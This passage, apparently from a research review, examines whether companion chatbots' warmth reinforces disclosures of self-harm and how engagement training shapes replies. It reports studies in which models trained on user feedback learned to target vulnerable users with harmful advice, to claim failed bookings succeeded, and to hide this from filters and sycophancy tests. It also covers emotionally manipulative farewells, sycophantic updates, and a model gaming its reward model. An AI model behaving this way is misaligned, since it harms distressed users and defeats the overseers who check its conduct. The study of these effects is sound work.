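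None of the five studies compares how warmly chatbots reply to closely matched messages with and without self-harm. Researchers could do this with a paired test, writing sets of three messages of similar length: one about the user's ordinary day, one about feeling very low, and one that expresses the same low mood but also mentions self-harm. They would send each message from an identical copy of one conversation and collect several replies to each, because chatbots rarely answer the same way twice. Simulated users would be enough, so nobody at risk would have to take part, and the messages wouldn't need to describe any method of self-harm.

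The test includes a low-mood message because a chatbot might be responding to sadness rather than to self-harm. If the low-mood and self-harm messages draw equally warm replies, the chatbot offers no extra reward for mentioning self-harm. Comparing self-harm only with small talk would not separate the two effects.

The researchers should then remove any mention of self-harm or helplines from the replies, so that people who don't know the purpose of the test can rate each reply for warmth without being influenced by the topic. Software could record the length of each reply, the number of questions and any terms of endearment.

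In a hypothetical comparison of 200 pairs of low-mood and self-harm messages, both replies are warm in 90 pairs and neither is warm in 30. Only the reply to self-harm is warm in 60 pairs, and only the reply to low mood is warm in the other 20. The contingency is (60 − 20) ÷ 200 = 0.2, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.12 to 0.28. Researchers should also report the average warmth of each set of replies.

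Researchers would need to repeat the test in different circumstances. Vollmer and colleagues showed in their work with families that an average can hide a contingency that appears only when attention has lapsed, so some conversations should include a stretch of flat replies before the disclosure. Others could describe increasingly serious self-harm, to see whether the chatbot's warmth increases with severity. A third set would spread the disclosures over several weeks on an app that remembers earlier chats.

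As a check, researchers could use logs from real users to compare the chatbot's warmth just after a person discloses harm with its warmth after the same person's other messages. This comparison would be harder to interpret, because people may disclose self-harm when a conversation has already become intimate. Neither method would show whether any extra warmth changes what users do.

### Judging whole conversations

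Researchers can compare two replies to show that a chatbot responds more warmly to one subject than to another, but they need a long series of replies to show that the difference is growing.

Chu and colleagues argue for judging safety over whole conversations and over time, though their concern is different. GPT-4.1 asked fewer follow-up questions over several weeks, a change that an audit in the first week would have missed. Each reply also depended partly on earlier ones. When the researchers' model used the chatbot's previous reply as well as the user's latest message, it predicted the type of the next reply correctly 5 to 18 percentage points more often. An auditor who sends one prompt on a new account therefore misses the effect of earlier replies.

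In one of Liao and colleagues' conversations, a content filter interrupted a Character.AI character at turn 18, long after the simulated user had begun to disclose a suicide plan. The character carried on at the next turn, so a reviewer who saw only the interruption would wrongly conclude that the safeguard had worked.

Longer assessments are harder because they require either private chat histories or simulated users who remain believable for weeks. In Liao and colleagues' pilot tests, most simulated conversations had settled into a pattern by about 15 turns, so adding more turns may not reproduce a relationship that lasts for months.

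A score for a whole conversation could also hide one harmful reply among many good ones. Liao and colleagues avoid this by marking a conversation as harmful if it contains any harmful reply.

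## Whether a chatbot's attention changes what users do next

If a chatbot's warmth reinforces disclosures of self-harm, people who get warmer replies should go on to disclose self-harm more often. No published study appears to have measured whether they do. Researchers have instead made chatbots friendlier or more agreeable, then asked people how they felt and what they planned to do. In a few experiments, they also observed what people did next.

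### Five doses of friendliness

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how friendly a chatbot was to the people using it. A language model turns a conversation into long lists of numbers before it replies. The researchers trained a steering vector, a fixed pattern they could add to those numbers, to make Meta's Llama-3.1-70B seek a relationship with the user. Adding the vector made the model joke, express emotion, talk about itself and claim experiences it had never had, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They tested five doses of the vector, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0 is the unaltered model. The typical model released in 2025 was about as friendly as Llama at a dose of 0.3.

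Nearly 2,000 adults, who matched the UK population in age, gender and race, each talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers chose at random which version each person used and whether they talked about personal and emotional topics or debated government policy.

Kirk and colleagues distinguish liking an experience from wanting more of it, because people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. Wanting is closer to reinforcement than liking is, since a reinforcer doesn't have to be pleasant. The table compares the two friendly versions with the two cold ones.

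| Outcome | Friendly versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was (0–100) | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was (0–100) | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was (0–100) | +0.2, no clear difference |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts (0–100) | +2.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
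| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations, no clear difference |

Over time, people liked the friendly versions a little less and the cold ones more. In the first session they found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Sadness at the end of the week, the main measure of wanting, rose over the month in every group, and rose faster with friendlier versions. Most of that rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so some of it may be the ordinary sadness people feel when something ends.

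Attachment and the intention to seek AI companionship both peaked at a moderate dose of friendliness (0.5), and the friendliest version put some people off.

Over the month, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a friendly version instead of a cold one, and for every 11 who discussed their feelings with a friendly version instead of debating policy with a cold one. The evidence for the one-in-23 difference is borderline, because the researchers tested only for an increase.

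This is the best evidence that a chatbot's warmth changes what people want from it, but it has little bearing on harmful disclosures. The steering vector affected every reply, whatever the user had written. A participant who mentioned a bad day got roughly the same extra friendliness as one who mentioned a football match, so the experiment varied the amount of warmth but did not make it depend on what users wrote. The results therefore bear most directly on whether people turn to chatbots for company, and only indirectly on what they tell the chatbots.

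There is little behavioural evidence even on that question. The researchers paid people to attend, so attendance can't show who wanted to come back. The one free choice came at the end, when participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. About 44% did, but people with friendly versions were not clearly more likely to do so than people with cold ones. Among those who said goodbye, 15.8% of people with the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% of people with the other versions.

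Of the study's measures, comfort in sharing personal thoughts is the closest to disclosure. The chatbot's friendliness raised it slightly, but the topic mattered more. People who discussed their feelings were 4 points more comfortable than the policy group in the first week and 9 points more in the fourth. That could reflect either reward or trust. The researchers measured comfort with a single question and did not report how much people disclosed.

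The friendly versions also lifted people's mood by about 2.5 points straight after a conversation, which supports the idea that warm replies bring some relief. That effect shrank over the month. Participants who discussed their feelings ended the study in slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they had about the same emotional health as a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once, so the policy debates may have helped people rather than the emotional conversations harming them.

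People who talked to the friendly versions also did not become lonelier or less connected to others, at least within a month. That result counts against the worry that warmth draws users away from people. But a few minutes a day may be too little to replace time with other people.

### Voices, topics and time spent

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports another four-week trial, with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages, run by a team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

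Neither the voice nor the type of conversation made a significant difference to any of the four outcomes. The engaging voice was the closest the trial came to testing extra warmth, so this is mild evidence against warmth having large effects. But with about 330 people in each of the three modes, the trial could easily have missed a small effect, such as a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation.

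Fang and colleagues found that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. People who trusted the chatbot more or found it more socially attractive also did worse. The trial was randomised, but the researchers did not randomise how long anyone chatted or how much they trusted the chatbot, so heavy use might make people lonelier, or lonely people might use chatbots more.

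### Agreement and unresolved quarrels

The friendlier versions in Kirk and colleagues' study were also much more sycophantic, so participants got more agreement as well as more warmth. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested agreement more directly, in two experiments on quarrels.

In the first study, 804 people read about a conflict in which most human readers had judged one person to be in the wrong. They imagined being that person and read a chatbot reply that either endorsed the person's actions or didn't. In the second study, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not.

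People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot about their own conflict rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were about half a point less willing to apologise, change their behaviour or otherwise repair things. Both effects were larger for the imagined conflicts, at about two points and one and a half points respectively. In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

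So a single conversation can change what people intend to do about someone in their life. A user who has just fallen out with their family could be left with one fewer person to turn to. The sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or discuss their point of view, which may be how it discouraged people from making up with them.

In the first experiment, Cheng and colleagues also made some replies sound human and others machine-like. The effect of agreement held in both styles. A chatbot could presumably be tender towards someone who has hurt themselves without endorsing what they did, and these experiments don't suggest that tenderness alone would have the same effect.

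These findings don't demonstrate reinforcement, however. Minutes after the conversation, people reported how willing they were to return, but nobody tracked whether they did, or whether they brought more quarrels when they did. The researchers also chose fairly mild conflicts to avoid upsetting people.

### Emotional messages at goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. They then reproduced the apps' tactics in experiments with about 3,300 American adults and measured what people did next. When a participant said goodbye, the chatbot replied with either an ordinary farewell or an emotional message, such as one that made the person feel guilty or hinted at something they would miss.

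The most effective messages increased users' activity after they said goodbye by up to 14 times, though from a low baseline, since most people have little to add after an ordinary farewell. The researchers traced the effect to curiosity and anger, and found no sign that people stayed because they were enjoying themselves. Some of the messages also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app.

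This is the nearest test of a chatbot using emotion to prolong a behaviour. The user said goodbye, the chatbot sent its message, and the user wrote again, so the message acted as a prompt for the extra writing. To act as a reinforcer, it would have to make people more likely to repeat what came before it, which was saying goodbye. For instance, a user might learn that announcing their departure brings affection, and start announcing it more often. Testing this would take many conversations with the same person.

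The same distinction applies to self-harm. When a chatbot responds tenderly to a mention of self-harm and ends with a question, the user will usually answer, and the answer will usually be about self-harm. Mentions of self-harm would therefore rise over the next few messages even if the reply had no lasting effect on the user.

### What users report

Surveys and online posts cover people using the real products over longer periods, including people in distress whom researchers would exclude from an experiment, but they are much worse than experiments at showing cause and effect.

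Zhang and colleagues found that people who used Character.AI's chatbots more intensively tended to report higher well-being. But users who gave companionship as their main purpose scored 0.48 lower on a standardised scale of well-being than those who didn't, and the gap was wider among people who used the chatbots intensively or disclosed more to them.

That last result could equally mean that confiding in a chatbot makes people worse off or that unhappy people seek companionship and have more to confide. The survey measured everything at one time, so it can't show whether the confiding or the unhappiness came first. Something else, such as a bereavement, could also have caused both.

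Zhang and colleagues also found that people who had used the chatbots for longer used them more intensively, which they say is consistent with a cycle of reinforcement. But people who lost interest had presumably left before the survey, and this alone would make long-term users' average use more intensive.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence on AI did not predict worse mental health later. Wanting company and an escape from feelings accounted for much of the link. This supports the idea that distress leads people to AI, though the study concerned AI use in general, not companion chatbots or self-harm.

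Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin surveyed 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17. Nagata and colleagues report that 14.7% of them said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. Younger teenagers reported both more often than older ones.

It is unclear whether the survey's percentages are shares of all the teenagers or only of chatbot users. Florida Atlantic University's press release, *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*, describes the overall rate of harm both ways. *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions* (Gallagher, 2026) treats it as a share of users. If the 14.7% is also a share of users, who made up 60.2% of the sample, it equals just under 9% of all the teenagers.

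Either figure would be worrying, but neither shows that chatbots increased self-harm. The teenagers reported what a chatbot had done, and the percentages don't show whether they hurt themselves more often afterwards. Teenagers who were already harming themselves had more reason to raise the subject, and so more chances to get a dangerous reply. Some teenagers may have counted a clumsy or ambiguous reply as encouragement. Boys and heterosexual teenagers reported many of the harms more often than others, which surprised the researchers because earlier work had found that LGBTQ+ young people face more risk online.

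The question was also about open encouragement, while the reinforcement hypothesis concerns replies that look kind.

In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of behavioural addiction in 8,207 descriptions of conversations with AI companions, extracted from about 249,000 Reddit posts. When the companion played a romantic partner, 38% of the descriptions suggested that the user relied on it to manage their mood. Relief from a bad mood could act as negative reinforcement, making the user more likely to open the app again. But the researchers inferred these signs from what people chose to post, and did not diagnose anyone.

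Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 posts that seemed to come from teenagers. Many of the writers knew the companion was artificial and still felt guilt, obligation or grief towards it. This is some reason to think a program's affection can influence people much as a person's does. People without strong feelings about a chatbot are less likely to post about it, so the posts can't be used to estimate how common this is.

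### The missing measurement

*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on how chatbots respond to suicidal young people. It finds no study that followed young users over time to see how chatbots affect suicide risk, help-seeking or treatment. Nearly all the research tests only the chatbot's replies.

Many people are in the situation such a study would examine. The Washington Times (2026) reports that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had turned to a chatbot when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier, and that most had told nobody. The rise is not evidence of reinforcement, because it could come entirely from people trying chatbots for the first time.

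A direct experiment would be unethical because researchers would have to randomly assign people at risk to receive warmer or cooler replies after they disclosed self-harm. The warmer replies could do harm if the reinforcement hypothesis is right, and the cooler ones could if the protective view is right. But researchers could test the learning process using a harmless topic.

### A harmless version of the experiment

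Suppose that adults with no recent history of self-harm chat with a companion chatbot for ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about anything they like. The researchers are studying mentions of small annoyances, such as a late bus or a lost umbrella, but don't tell participants this until the end. In the first week the chatbot treats every subject alike, so the researchers can measure how often each person already mentions annoyances. For the next two weeks they randomly assign people to three groups.

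| Group | Warm replies to annoyances | Warm replies to everything else | Contingency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectively warm | 90% | 50% | 0.4 |
| Evenly warm | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Evenly plain | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The first two groups differ only in how warmly the chatbot responds to other subjects. If contingent attention reinforces disclosure, the selectively warm group should start to mention annoyances more often than the evenly warm group. If warmth works mainly by building trust, the evenly warm group should mention them at least as often as the selectively warm group, and both should mention them more than the evenly plain group. If both processes are at work, the selectively warm group should mention annoyances most often and the evenly plain group least often.

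In the fourth week the chatbot becomes evenly warm with everyone. A reinforced habit of complaining should fade once it no longer brings extra warmth, but people who had simply come to trust the chatbot would have no reason to complain less.

To avoid the problem with prompts in the farewell experiments, the researchers should count only annoyances mentioned in the first message of each session, before the chatbot has replied. Users could still be thinking about a follow-up question from the day before, so the chatbot should ask the same number of questions in all three groups.

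People who don't know which group a message came from could also rate how bad each annoyance sounds. To test escalation, the researchers could add a group in which the chatbot replies more warmly to worse annoyances, and see whether the annoyances people describe get worse. Participants could also keep a separate daily record of what went wrong. If their messages became more dramatic but their records didn't, the attention would have changed what they told the chatbot more than what happened to them.

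The experiment would need about 270 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 6 percentage points in the share of sessions that open with an annoyance. This assumes that the share varies between people with a standard deviation of 25 points. Kirk and colleagues had around 400 people on each dose, so an experiment of this size is feasible. If anyone mentioned self-harm, the chatbot should abandon the experiment's rules and respond as helpfully as it could.

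A positive result would show that a chatbot's attention can reinforce a kind of disclosure, but not that it can reinforce self-injury. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because a tender reply might matter far more to someone who is desperate and alone than to someone who has missed a bus.

### Learning from real disclosures

Researchers could study real harmful disclosures without changing anyone's replies. Zuromski and colleagues suggest following adolescents at high risk, for example after a hospital stay, and asking them several times a day about their mood, suicidal thoughts and whom they have turned to. Participants could also choose to share their chatbot transcripts. This would show whether self-harm, and not only talk of it, became more frequent after warm replies.

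A serious difficulty would remain, because a chatbot may respond most warmly to the people in the worst state, who are also the most likely to disclose harm again. Researchers could get around this because chatbots usually generate their words partly at random, so the same message can get a warmer reply on one occasion than on another. With access to the same version of the model, they could generate 20 alternative replies to each disclosure and check whether the reply the user actually received was warmer or cooler than average. That difference would be close to random. If people who happened to get a warmer reply disclosed harm or injured themselves again sooner, the reply would be a likely cause.

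The method would need a company's cooperation and a great many conversations. Even the long chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied contained only 69 such disclosures.

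## What training for engagement does to a chatbot's responses

Nobody has yet tested whether warm replies lead people to disclose self-harm more often, but it is easier to study how training for engagement changes a chatbot's replies. Companies have described how they trained chatbots to hold people's attention, and researchers have run similar training with simulated users. An engagement metric could change how a chatbot talks to people in distress if the company uses it to choose which draft a user sees, to train the model or to decide which version to release.

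### Chai and the replies that users answer

Chai is an app where people talk to chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the app's developers lengthened these conversations. Chatbots in 2023 were far weaker than today's, but the method is simple and unusually well documented.

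The developers needed examples of engaging and unengaging replies, and paying people to label them would have been slow and expensive. They took the labels from users' behaviour instead. In its simplest form, the rule was

label = 1 if the user sent another message after the reply, and 0 if the conversation ended there

A stricter version counted a reply as engaging only if at least K more messages followed it. With K = 2, the last two replies in every conversation counted as failures. K = 2 worked better than K = 1, and higher values didn't help.

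The developers used these labels to train a small language model as a reward model, which predicted whether a user would answer a given reply. They then applied best-of-4 selection, without retraining the chatbot. For each message, the chatbot wrote four drafts, the reward model scored them, and the user saw only the draft with the highest score.

In live tests, using a reward model trained on 12 million examples to select replies lengthened the average conversation by about 50%. The largest gain in any test was 70%. The developers also tracked whether new users came back over 30 days. In this test, some reward models predicted whether the user would press a button to get a different reply. Pressing it suggests that the user disliked the first reply.

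| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These changes are relative to the same chatbot without selection. If 10 in 100 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30.3% gain raises that to about 13. The reward model that lengthened conversations the most increased return visits the least, so a chatbot trained for long conversations may behave quite differently from one trained for return visits.

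The labelling rule ignores what the conversation is about. If a user mentions self-harm and the chatbot replies with a tender question, the user will probably answer, and the reply gets a 1. A reply that persuades the user to put the phone down and wake a parent achieves one of the best possible outcomes, but it gets a 0, as a failure, because the conversation ends.

Most conversations presumably end for reasons unrelated to the chatbot's last reply, such as the user needing to eat or sleep. Chai Research, the company behind the app, wrote on its blog that it served more than 70 million replies a day, of which about 6 million ended a conversation. With that much data, random endings make little difference to what the reward model learns. But if referrals to other people regularly end conversations, more data will teach the reward model to penalize referrals more reliably.

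Irvine and colleagues measured how long people talked to the chatbot and whether they returned, but did not compare the content of the chosen and rejected drafts. Their results therefore don't show whether selecting drafts made the chatbot more affectionate.

### A worked example of selection

A small calculation can show how selection might affect contingency. All the numbers in it are assumed. Suppose that after a harmful disclosure, a quarter of the chatbot's drafts are intensely affectionate, and that the reward model always prefers an affectionate draft to a plain one. With four drafts, the user gets an affectionate reply unless all four are plain. The probability of an affectionate reply is therefore

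1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.68

Selection has raised the share of affectionate replies from 25% to 68% without any change to the chatbot.

If the chatbot's drafts were equally affectionate on every subject, it would now respond affectionately to 68% of all messages and the contingency would be zero. But a model trained on human writing will probably write more affectionately about pain than about football. Suppose that only 10% of its drafts after ordinary messages are affectionate, and the reward model still prefers affection on every subject.

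| Drafts per reply | Affectionate replies after a disclosure | Affectionate replies after other messages | Contingency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% | 0.15 |
| 4 | 68% | 34% | 0.34 |
| 16 | 99% | 81% | 0.18 |

Choosing from four drafts more than doubles the contingency, even though the reward model treats every subject alike. With 16 drafts, the chatbot is affectionate about nearly everything and the contingency falls again. Moderate pressure towards warmth could therefore be worse in this respect than strong pressure, although a chatbot that is intensely affectionate about everything has other problems.

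To see how contingency might affect the user, let p be the share of their messages that contain a harmful disclosure. In each round, which could be a week, p changes as follows:

new p = p + a × c × (1 − p)

Here *c* is the contingency and *a* is how strongly the user responds to it. The last term keeps *p* from rising above 1. If *p* starts at 0.10, with *a* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.5, the first round adds 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.045, and after ten rounds *p* is about 0.46. If *c* = 0, *p* stays at 0.10 however affectionate the chatbot is.

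With the contingencies in the table, p reaches 0.23 after ten rounds if the chatbot writes one draft per reply, and 0.36 if it writes four. The increase to 0.23 would happen without any selection for engagement, and selection causes the further increase to 0.36.

The formula assumes that attention reinforces disclosure, so it can't be used as evidence for that claim. Nobody has measured *a*, which may be zero for many people. The formula also leaves out recovery, boredom and everything else in the user's life. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, for example, people liked a friendly chatbot less as the weeks passed, and a fading reward might keep *p* from rising as much.

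### Fifteen versions at Meta

Meta, a much larger company, has published a more recent account. The company lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of the model behind these characters, with the explicit goal of increasing engagement.

Meta's team had paid annotators read a conversation and rank two possible replies by how engaging they were. The team trained reward models on these rankings, then used the models' scores to train the next version of the chatbot. It also trained models on real users' behaviour, including one that predicted whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes of a reply and another that predicted whether they would give it a thumbs-up. The team used these predictions to help choose which draft replies the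 next version would learn to imitate. Meta's chatbot was therefore trained on replies that had already been filtered, whereas Chai filtered each reply while the user waited.

The team then ran A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users the new version and compare them with users of the old one. Each test lasted seven days and measured how regularly people used the characters (breadth) and how much active users interacted with them (depth). After the public launch in July 2024, seven of the eight new versions increased both. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

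Version 12 was the exception. The reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on real users' conversations, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations with the company's own testers. In the live test, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Version 12 had learned to produce replies that scored well without being more engaging, and it used far more emojis. The team has since treated it as a warning sign when a new version's replies score higher more than 65% of the time.

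Version 12 failed on the measure that Meta was trying to improve, so the live test exposed the problem. A version that harmed a small group of users while raising engagement would have passed the same test.

Nie and colleagues also explain why they did not train the chatbot directly on predictions of what users would do. People often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night, so a model trained on thumbs-up would learn to flatter. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a similar problem in another live test, in which researchers trained a chatbot to attract "love" reactions. They tested three versions, each on at least a million prompts. The chatbot received more "love" reactions as the researchers gave them more weight in training, but the version trained with the most weight on them began to end conversations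 unnecessarily.

Chai's labels would have pushed a chatbot in the opposite direction. After a disclosure of self-harm, a model trained on continued conversation might ask another question, while one trained on reactions might send a loving goodbye. Nobody has tested either prediction, but to predict the effects of engagement training, a developer needs to know which measure of engagement the company uses.

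The tone of Meta's characters also changed over the 15 versions. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share that sounded preachy fell from about 25% to under 18%. In real users' conversations, unnecessary refusals fell from over 20% to under 5%. People who worry about cold responses to self-harm might welcome fewer lectures and refusals, but these figures are for conversations in general, not replies to people in distress.

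Meta's safety filters remove unsafe conversations from the training data and block unsafe messages and replies during live chats. Each version must also pass automated checks and tests in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour. If the filters catch a disclosure of self-harm, the user gets a blocked message instead of a tender reply, and the conversation never enters the training data. But someone who writes only that they "did it again last night" might get past the filters, and the engagement training would then treat that conversation like any other.

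### Simulated users who reward harmful advice

An earlier calculation showed that a more tender chatbot could lose its commercial advantage if its tenderness irritated other users. A model can avoid this loss by giving certain replies only to the users who like them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training can produce this selectivity.

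They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been trained for safety and behaved well in nearly all their scenarios. In the therapy setting, it received notes about a user's history and personality, along with a message about a problem, such as a temptation to drink or steal. It wrote one reply, and another copy of Llama played the user and rated that reply from 1 to 10. The 12 kinds of problem included gambling, violence and social isolation, but not self-injury.

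In each round, the researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as if the user had given a thumbs-up, and the bottom sixteenth as if the user had given a thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on these examples, collected new conversations and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

Some simulated users were gameable, meaning that they could give positive feedback to harmful responses. They wanted to do something harmful and rated the chatbot highly when it supported them. When every user was gameable, the chatbot began to encourage harmful behaviour within a few rounds. The researchers then made most users prefer sound advice. Even when only 2% were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and to advise the rest appropriately.

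At first, the notes made the two groups easy to tell apart, describing gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. The researchers then tried less obvious clues, with equal numbers of each type of user. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others, and the chatbot learned to target gameable users even faster. In another, it had no notes and the opening messages were identical, so it had to work out each user's type from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

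A disclosure of self-harm would be a much clearer clue than a favourite colour. The chatbot wouldn't need any information about the user's personality, because the disclosure is in the message it is answering. If people who disclose self-harm respond to tenderness more than other users do, training on their feedback could make a chatbot especially tender after disclosures.

This is an extrapolation, because the experiment differs from the reinforcement hypothesis in several ways. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful acts, not to comfort people who disclose them. The researchers trained it on users' ratings, not on conversation length or return visits. They also designed the gameable users to reward harmful replies, so the experiment shows how a model can respond to such users but not how common they are. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority of such users is enough, and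 their 2% result supports this. They did not test real users, partly because doing so in these settings could be unethical.

### Safeguards that only partly worked

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harmful behaviour by adding examples from existing safety datasets to each round of training. The chatbot's behaviour in the therapy setting improved little, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data.

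The researchers also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. They gave it a general instruction in one version, a list of principles in another, and a five-point scale of harm in a third. In a fourth, they used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

In the therapy setting, the filter was good at removing openly harmful replies, but the chatbot still learned from the borderline replies that remained to encourage harmful behaviour. In another setting, users asked for help with bookings and the booking tool failed. Without a filter, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. With a filter, it stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking, which was harder to detect.

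Such a filter would be even less useful against extra warmth after disclosures of self-harm. A tender reply to someone who has hurt themselves may be entirely appropriate, so checking each conversation separately gives no reason to remove it.

Standard tests also failed to detect the change. Williams and colleagues gave the trained models two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. One of the sycophancy tests checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a wrong one. The scores were often no worse than before training, even for models trained only on gameable users. When 2% of users were gameable, the scores were no different from those before training. Adding safety data improved the scores without making the therapy replies much safer, so a developer who relied on the tests could have concluded that the added data had worked.

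The researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before it replied. The model nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. Someone reviewing that reasoning could easily mistake the response for a caring one.

### Later experiments with other models

Williams and colleagues also found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which was more than three times the size of their Llama model. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) later adapted three of the settings and trained 11 models from four developers. Half of the simulated users were gameable.

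In the therapy setting, larger models learned to behave less harmfully towards gameable users. The correlation between model size and harmfulness was −0.84, on a scale from −1 to 1. In a setting where users asked a general-purpose chatbot whether to try something risky for the first time, larger models behaved more harmfully, with a correlation of +0.81.

Further tests traced this reversal to differences between the settings, including the chatbot's role and how openly the prompt identified gameable users. The therapy prompt cast the chatbot as a counsellor and described the user's weaknesses, while the general-purpose chatbot had to infer from a message's style that the user wanted approval. Companion chatbots usually play friends or partners and often have to infer what a user wants, so the general-purpose setting may better predict their behaviour. But the largest of the 11 models had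 14 billion parameters, and all were old by 2026, so the trend may not continue in the best current models.

Eshuijs and colleagues also used a different training method, which compares several replies to the same message, so a model can learn only from replies it already tends to write. Williams and colleagues picked the highest-rated replies from many conversations, which gave rare harmful replies a better chance of influencing the model. This difference may help explain why some models in the later study resisted becoming harmful. Larger models could also earn high ratings in the therapy setting without encouraging harm, for example through their tone, so training a chatbot to please its users doesn't necessarily make it harm them, even when some would reward it for doing so.

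These experiments gave the model at least some clue about which users were gameable. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when users' wishes are hidden. They trained a model to be empathetic in conversations with simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They based the training reward on the user's emotional reaction and varied the share of these validation-seeking users from zero to 50%.

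They then tested the models on 1,000 Reddit posts whose writers asked whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had judged half of the writers to be at fault. Before training, the model told 34% of this group that they weren't at fault. That share didn't rise after training on conversations with no validation-seekers, but it rose by three to four percentage points for every ten percentage points of validation-seekers in the training conversations.

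Asking the models to say if the poster was wrong did little to limit the effect of training. Among posters who were at fault, approval rose by 11 percentage points for those who made this request and by 13 points for those who made no special request. The models had become more likely to approve of everyone, but no worse at telling who was at fault.

After training in which the model could see each user's goal, it approved of at least 96% of people who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault. When people at fault had not said they wanted validation, it approved of them less often than it had before training.

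These results suggest that training a chatbot on users' reactions could affect its replies to disclosures of self-harm in two ways. First, the model could learn to respond with special warmth, because it can detect the disclosure. Second, if it can't tell whether a person wants comfort, permission to self-harm or a helpline number, it may settle on the reply that pleases people on average and use that reply even with people it harms.

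The study also gives reason to doubt that training a chatbot to please users always makes it warmer. Zhang, Xie and colleagues counted a reply as approval only if it named no fault, and warm but candid replies rarely qualified. The trained models became more agreeable, but their scores on a separate measure of emotional validation stayed about the same or fell slightly.

Newer methods may reveal more about what individual users want. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* describes a reward model that uses a user's long-term history, which made the trained models better at personalisation. A chatbot trained this way could learn that one person prefers blunt advice and that another stays longest when the chatbot responds tenderly to their self-harm.

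### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that became the best-known case of a company releasing a chatbot that pleased users too much. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the chatbot's memory and other features. Each change had looked useful on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. As well as flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

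The update had done well in an A/B test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, report that engineers had created many candidate versions and tested a handful on some users. Four employees told the reporters that users given one version, which staff called HH, preferred its replies and were more likely to come back every day.

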